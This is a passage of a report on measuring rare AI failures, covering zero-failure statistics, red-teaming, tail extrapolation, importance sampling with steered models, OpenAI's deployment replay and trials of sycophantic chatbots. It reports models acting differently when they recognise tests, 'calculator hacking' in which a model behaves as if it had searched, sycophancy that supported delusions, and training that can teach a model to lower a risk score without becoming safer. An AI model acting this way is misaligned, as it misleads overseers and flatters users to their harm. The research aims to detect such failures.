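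Real graders can have far higher error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation just after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 30 million harmless conversations would produce 300,000 false flags, which would take one full-time reviewer about 12 years to check. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for monitoring live use, where staff can start with the flags that the model rates as most urgent. The method caught 94% of the high-priority conversations.

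Missed cases are more serious than false alarms because they make a product look safer than it is. If the grader catches a share s of the dangerous replies, and reviewers confirm none of its flags, the limit from the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With n at 30 million and s at 78%, the limit rises from one in 10 million to one in 7.8 million. The company would need about 38 million conversations to restore the original limit. This correction is modest, but it depends on knowing s. Zhang and colleagues measured the 78% against another classifier, and both may miss some of the same dangerous replies.

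The company can plant several hundred replies known to be dangerous among the test conversations and count how many the grader finds. Drug researchers do something similar when they include a treatment with a known effect on the QT interval. The planted replies should be varied and include subtle ones, because a grader that catches every obvious example may still miss the difficult cases. Reading a random sample of the conversations the grader passed would not help much, since reviewers would almost never come across a case of Harm A.

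Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends comparing graders with human experts and publishing how often they agree. It also lists having a model grade itself or a closely related model as a common fault of evaluations. A model that has learned the wrong dose will probably approve that dose when it checks its own answer. Self-assessment can add inexpensive monitoring, but a company should not rely on it alone when it reports that a test found no problems.

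### Red-teaming and stress tests

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. A red team may include security specialists, doctors, members of the public or other AI models. In a stress test, testers put the system under unusually difficult conditions. For the memory feature, they might give the chatbot two years of contradictory notes about a user's medicines and then ask it about a dose.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure is possible, and the developer can then study the cause and try to fix it. But a red team's success rate, like the rate of harm at high doses in animal tests, does not carry over to ordinary use. If a red team gets a dangerous reply in five of 200 attempts, the 2.5% rate applies to that team's methods, and the rate for ordinary users could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

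A company therefore needs both red-teaming, which shows what someone can get the model to do, and a sample that resembles real use, which is better for estimating how often it will happen. The company needs that estimate for accidental harms such as Harm A. But if a single success could help someone make a biological weapon, the average rate across ordinary conversations hardly matters, and the company should put more weight on determined attempts to break its safeguards.

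A red team that finds nothing has shown only that its members failed with the time, skill and access they had. A company can make this result more informative by comparing the team with other attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan for an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026, and recorded the goal as complete in October. The comparison helps show how thorough the system's search is, although a well-funded attacker may search longer or think of something new.

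### Reporting zero failures

Anthropic's November 2026 guidance covers the design, running and reporting of safety evaluations, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It also notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations in any safety plan or regulatory process. For a test with no failures, the report should include:

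- *Sample size.* The number of conversations, the number of distinct scenarios behind them, and the version of the system that the company tested.
- *Source of prompts.* Who or what wrote them, how they differ from real use, and which languages and groups of users they cover.
- *Grader error.* The share of planted failures that the grader caught, the number of conversations it flagged, and how many of those people checked.
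- *Upper bound.* The highest rate consistent with the result at a stated level of confidence, and the number of events it would allow at the planned scale.

For the invented chatbot, such a report might read:

*The company tested the release version in 30 million simulated conversations, built from 3 million distinct scenarios. Staff wrote a tenth of the scenarios, and an AI model wrote the rest. The grader caught 285 of 300 planted dangerous replies. It also flagged 3,000 other conversations, and reviewers judged all of them harmless. Counting each scenario only once, and assuming that real conversations resemble the scenarios, the rate of dangerous replies is below about one in 950,000 with 95% confidence. At 500 million conversations a week, this allows up to about 530 dangerous replies a week.*

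A reader who knew only that 30 million conversations had produced no failures would calculate a limit of 50 a week.

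## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test that produces no dangerous replies can still show how close the model came to producing one. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times may get a dangerous answer the next time. Two prompts that got only refusals in a test can therefore carry very different risks. Several new methods measure those risks and use them to estimate failure rates too low for the test to detect, much as Hy's law uses blood test results to estimate the rate of fatal liver injury.

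### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Much of this work builds on a method that Anthropic published in February 2025. It has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, which is the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. If two of 1,000 answers to a prompt are dangerous, p is about 0.2%. When the behaviour is one exact sentence, researchers can calculate p without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word).

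2. Convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

   ψ = −log(−log p)

   The score rises with p. A probability of one in a million gives −2.63, and one in 10,000 gives −2.22.

3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

   log S = aψ + b

S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The negative slope a describes how quickly prompts become scarcer as the score rises. The intercept b is the line's value of log S at a score of zero.

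4. Extend the line. Among n prompts, about one should fall in the top 1/n, so set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

   Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

   Reversing step 2 turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)). (Anthropic's paper prints a minus sign before b, but the equation of the line gives a plus.)

Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest values in a large sample follow the Gumbel distribution, whose upper end is nearly straight on this scale.

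Suppose the worst 1% of test prompts have a p of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) ≈ −1.41

p = e^(−e^1.41) ≈ 1.7%

In this example, −log p falls by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, from 13.8 to 9.2, then 6.1, then 4.1. Even if the company saw no failures in testing, it should expect one of the public's first 100,000 prompts to cause a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

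Anthropic tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used small random subsets as the test and much larger ones to stand in for public use. In most of the experiments, they tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence because it took little compute to calculate.

Of the forecasts for the worst of 90,000 prompts based on a test of 900, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of model, test size and deployment size, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. In many of these misses, both the forecast and the true probability were probably tiny, since the average absolute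 error was less than two percentage points.

The method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release a model, and a 34% rate is too high for a company to rely on the forecasts without a safety margin.

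In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But this approach needed at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and 100 replies are far too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by five percentage points on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to its behavior in open-ended work.

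Anthropic never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the invented chatbot's 500 million weekly conversations would require a factor of 500,000. Extending the worked example's line that far would put the worst prompt at about 40%, but nobody has checked a forecast at that distance. The experiments also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask when a product changes.

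A company worried about Harm A needs more than the worst prompt, because it wants to know how many dangerous replies all its users will receive. Anthropic's method can also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one prompt produces a failure, can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. With 1,000 test prompts, Anthropic's forecasts of aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to tell whether Harm A is above or below a tolerable rate of one in 26 million.

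### When the line misses

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) attribute part of this method's error to noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a score that one prompt in 1,001 would reach. The true rarity of that score varies between samples, and on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. This agrees with Anthropic's own results, in which overestimates were about twice as common as underestimates.

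The true pattern may also curve rather than follow a straight line. The forecast will be too high if scores rise more slowly among the rarest prompts, and too low if they rise faster.

The most worrying error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

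Real prompts can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. A company therefore can't treat the method's general tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

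If a model's behaviour on common prompts does not indicate how it will behave on rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block adjustments that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's risk. In one experiment without this block, the forecasts improved, but the model's worst chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

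Their main language-model test was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so cut the error itself by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak vastly less likely.

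On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts, but cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new training improved the forecast about as much as training the agent to perform better.

These results come from models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. A harder problem is that the training set must already include the rare kind of prompt, so the remedy offers little protection against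 an attack nobody has thought of.

Harm A's hypothetical rate of one in 10 million could arise in two ways. In the first, one prompt in 5 million gets a dangerous reply half the time. A test of a million prompts would have only an 18% chance of including such a prompt, and extrapolating from the other prompts might not reveal the risk. In the second, every prompt has the same one-in-10-million chance of getting a dangerous reply, so the company could learn the rate from a single prompt if it could measure so small a probability.

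### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling is a standard statistical way to measure small probabilities. Researchers take samples from an altered source in which the rare event is common, and then give each sample a weight to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability under the original / probability under the altered source

The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular dangerous reply, and an altered version has a one-in-100 chance. Each time the altered version writes it, the researcher counts it as 1/10,000 of a failure. Ten such replies in 1,000 samples give

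10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

With the original model, the researcher would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the reply even once.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this approach to language models by varying the prompts while keeping the model fixed. They asked how often random text from a defined source, such as a string of Spanish words, would make a tiny model choose one particular token next. They ran more than four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing.

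Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extending it to rare outputs. This was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. They remain interested in this approach because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

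*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) confirms that, in practice, a search through possible inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest outputs, so their estimated probability is zero. A company could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the model is safe.

Later researchers kept the prompt fixed and altered the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed, using 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, that testing one reply per request can miss harmful replies. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Repeated sampling also changed the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B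 on single replies, but answered more of the requests harmfully after repeated sampling.

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues made a less safe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They blended this copy with the original so that the blend stayed similar to the original, sampled replies from the blend, and weighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

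They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. They had another AI model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one model, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of about one in a million, and a rewording of it had a probability of 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a product that millions of people will prompt in their own words. So Angell and colleagues estimated p for many prompts, then used extreme value theory to predict the highest p among prompts they had held back. This combines well with Anthropic's method, whose main practical difficulty is the resources needed to measure p.

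Importance sampling of this sort requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models. It also requires an altered copy that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original rarely but confidently gives a wrong dose, and the altered copy mostly produces insults, the sample may contain no wrong doses and the estimate will be too low.

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed extrapolating from an altered model instead of weighting its replies. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version that no longer refuses requests, and mixed the two models' predictions for each token in varying proportions. They then measured how often each mixture complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share grew. If mixtures containing 60%, 70% and 80% of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time,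 the line would predict a rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well each method could identify the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The new method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it outperformed importance sampling. But the test measured only how well each method separated risky requests from safer ones, which is easier than estimating the exact rate. It also covered only one small model, and they warn that the straight-line pattern may not hold elsewhere.

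Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed their tools from physics and chemistry, where researchers simulate rare events such as a change in a molecule's structure. Their framework, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has three stages:

- *Setup.* Choose a number that measures how unusual or harmful a reply is.
- *Estimation.* Start with one reply, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. Keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme values, and repeat this many thousands of times. Then correct for the bias to recover the true probabilities.
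- *Exploration.* Read the rare replies and look for what they have in common.

One test of the method used a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The failure was text that was too hard to read. The rarest examples were full of repeated syllables, so a developer could screen for them with a simple check for repetition. A developer who found a similar pattern in dangerous replies could build a filter for them before release.

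According to the plain-language summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events that would occur about once in a hundred trillion. Nobody can check such a figure by ordinary sampling. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of the rarest estimates changed substantially, though they think the order of magnitude is probably right. The method also suits readability because readability varies by degrees. Many dangers are either present in a reply or absent, so a developer would first have to invent a score for how close a reply comes to being dangerous.

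Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a newer method that samples only from the original model, without needing an altered one. As the model writes, the method regularly shifts sampling towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models. The method depends on detecting signs of the failure in an unfinished reply, which may be difficult if the only dangerous part is a number in the last sentence.

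Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. The danger is small if an isolated chatbot writes a bad reply that only a grader reads, but greater if an agent can run programs or send messages.

### Replaying real conversations

All these methods need prompts that resemble what people will ask. OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by using what people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that the company made public in June 2026. It has five steps:

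1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use AI graders to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
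5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is particularly valuable because it lets the company check whether its forecasts are accurate. Few safety evaluations produce a numerical prediction that can turn out wrong.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier models in retrospect. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not apply to them.

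In cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time (12 of 13). OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time (7 of 13), hardly better than chance. Thirteen cases are few, but the result makes sense. Prompts that caused an old model to fail test whether the company has fixed old faults, and may be a poor guide to how often a new model will fail in general.

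The typical forecast was also close to the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replay was more accurate in eight of those. This comparison is more useful for a company worried about surprises, but the company can't know before release which rates will change.

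The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates for some categories differed from the real ones, though they should have matched. They calculate that a perfect copy of the real system would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

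Calculator hacking also provided the best evidence that the automated search in step 3 works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But this is only one example of a fairly common fault, so it doesn't show that the search would find a rare one.

Replaying an AI agent's work is harder, because the agent may need files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original files and records of past responses, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

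Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is enough to flag a large problem in another company's model. However, the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to much weaker models.

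OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is almost exactly Harm A and is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. They suggest that future versions could include more of the riskiest conversations and then correct for this, a form of importance sampling.

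Replaying the old conversations would not test how the new chatbot uses the hypothetical memory feature, because they come from a chatbot without memory. The company would have to attach realistic memories to each conversation, or offer the feature to a small group first and replay their conversations. The method also can't measure changes in users over many months, because it regenerates one reply at a time.

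### Tests that models recognise

Language models often recognise when they are being tested. If they then behave more carefully, this would distort forecasts as well as test results that show no failures. Each measured elicitation probability would be too low, so a forecast based on these probabilities would be too low as well, even if the fitted line matched them closely.

Williams and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether the transcript came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for any reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise it.

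| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% to 26.8% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The model mistook some real conversations for tests, mainly because users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It recognised the traditional tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions. It classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which is a strong reason to use replayed conversations even where they predict rates no better than traditional tests do.

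The second column shows what the model could work out when asked, rather than what it was thinking about as it replied. The other two columns come closer to measuring the latter, but they miss anything the model left out of its written reasoning. Rates in both were highest on the alignment tests, where it matters most that the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

### Choosing a method

For Harm A, the company would do best to combine methods. It could start with replayed conversations that include realistic memories, use importance sampling to measure p for the prompts that look riskiest, and extend a line through those measurements to 500 million conversations. Red-teamers should look for rare kinds of prompt that the sample lacks, because the forecast can't account for them. The company should expect the result to be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

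The rates in the table are those at which researchers have tried each method, or the limits they have stated.

| Method | Suitable rate | What it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | Above about 1 in 200,000 messages | Recent real conversations, accurate graders and a close copy of the product | Commercial chatbots and coding agents |
| Line through the riskiest prompts | Worst prompt among up to 1,000 times as many as in the test | An elicitation probability for each prompt, and examples of every important kind of prompt | Commercial models, mostly with set sentences |
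| Importance sampling with an altered model | About 1 in 10,000 for one prompt | The model's weights and a less safe copy that fails in similar ways | Small open models |
| Extrapolating from mixtures of two models | About 1 in 100,000 for one prompt | Token probabilities from the original and a less safe version | One small open model |
| Importance sampling of prompts | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion random inputs | An exact description of the inputs, and some that trigger the failure | Tiny models with one-token outputs |
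| Dorman and colleagues' biased sampling | Down to about 1 in 100 trillion for one prompt | Millions of generated replies and a score that rises gradually towards failure | A tiny story-writing model |

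## Studying harms that build up with use

Harm B develops in people over months, so a developer cannot detect it by replaying old conversations or sampling more replies. Developers can study such harms with simulated users, early-warning measures, trials with volunteers, natural experiments, and groups of users who go without a feature for a long time. This list runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest studies can finish before release but provide little evidence about crises, while the most informative usually require the product to be in use already.

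### Simulated users

A company can simulate a year of conversations with the chatbot in a few days by having another AI model play the user. To test the memory feature, it might invent 1,000 users with different troubles and run each through 260 conversations (five a week for a year), once with memory and once without. Graders could compare how often the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in the first conversation, the fiftieth and the last. If agreement rises only in the runs with memory, the company has found a way memory might do harm and can try to fix it before releasing the feature.

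Graders need to judge the whole sequence of turns. Li and colleagues point out that a test with many turns can still miss a harmful pattern if graders label only the final answer.

Simulated users can't have crises, so simulations can't estimate how many crises a memory feature will cause. The model playing the user may also drop a false belief more readily than a frightened person would. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a worrying one is still a good reason to investigate.

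### Early-warning measures and the GPT-4o update

Researchers can also look for changes in real people, such as lost sleep or less contact with friends, that appear within weeks and might predict a later crisis. Studies of these changes need far fewer participants than studies of the crises themselves. About 1,570 people per group are enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in a loneliness score. But these changes are surrogate endpoints, meaning they stand in for the harm itself, and relying on them can mislead AI companies as it has misled doctors.

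AI companies routinely measure whether users like a reply. In April 2025, this measure helped persuade OpenAI to release a bad update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

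- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- The safety checks did not stop the launch. They concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and the release process included no test for sycophancy.

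OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

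In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main training signal holding sycophancy in check. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer that tests memory separately from the other changes in an update could miss this kind of interaction. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

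The company then promised to let deception, unreliability or personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

These changes would probably have caught the April update, because a reader can recognise flattery in a single reply. They would help less with Harm B, since none of them requires following users for a minimum time.

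### Trials that last for weeks

Later experiments have tested whether the chatbot people like best is also good for them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the largest of which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

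People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than those who used the neutral version, but were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The loss of satisfaction is small, but a developer using an A/B test that measured only preference would have chosen the version that caused it.

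Kirk, Davidson and colleagues controlled the dose more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used activation steering to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

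At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew. Across all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person developed this pattern. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, so a developer that tested only the most extreme version, as toxicologists test a top dose, would have underestimated attachment.

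Kirk and colleagues also tested memory, so their trial is the closest evidence on the invented feature. They randomly decided whose chatbot could see earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but after a month memory had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health, though it made them see the AI as slightly more like a friend. This is mildly reassuring about the first month of use, but a company can learn almost nothing about Harm B from it, because at the invented background rate, 2,028 people would have about 0.16 crises in four weeks.

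*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

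The same trial is often cited for its finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone who is becoming lonelier may chat more, so the random assignment cannot establish whether the heavier use came before or after these changes.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows how much a comparison group matters. In this trial of a well-being app for students, loneliness fell over the semester both with and without the app, but faster with it. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole improvement. The trial also shows that a chatbot designed to support well-being can help people.

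The result also depends on what the comparison group does instead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person. In other experiments, companions did better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal.

People who don't use AI are becoming harder to find, so some researchers now study its effects by having users stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so few used it for company.

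Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and those participants met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Participants' general well-being and emotional state did not measurably change.

The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with daily minutes of use. The link with account age is consistent with a harm that builds up over time, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The results also call for caution because Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of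 the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

Longer studies exist, but they lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 initial participants completed the follow-up. The study would understate the harm if the people doing worst were the most likely to drop out, and overstate it if they were the most likely to stay.

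### Natural experiments and lost skills

In a natural experiment, researchers use a change that would have happened anyway, such as a product's launch in one country six months before another. They can study far more people than they could recruit, but only after someone has released the product. The invented company could learn from a competitor's launch, or from its own launch in one country before launching in the next. The GPT-4o update was a poor natural experiment for slow harms because it reached everyone at about the same time and lasted only a few days.

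The simplest natural experiment compares the same people before and after a change. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths during colonoscopies in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

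Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. But other differences could have lowered it, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

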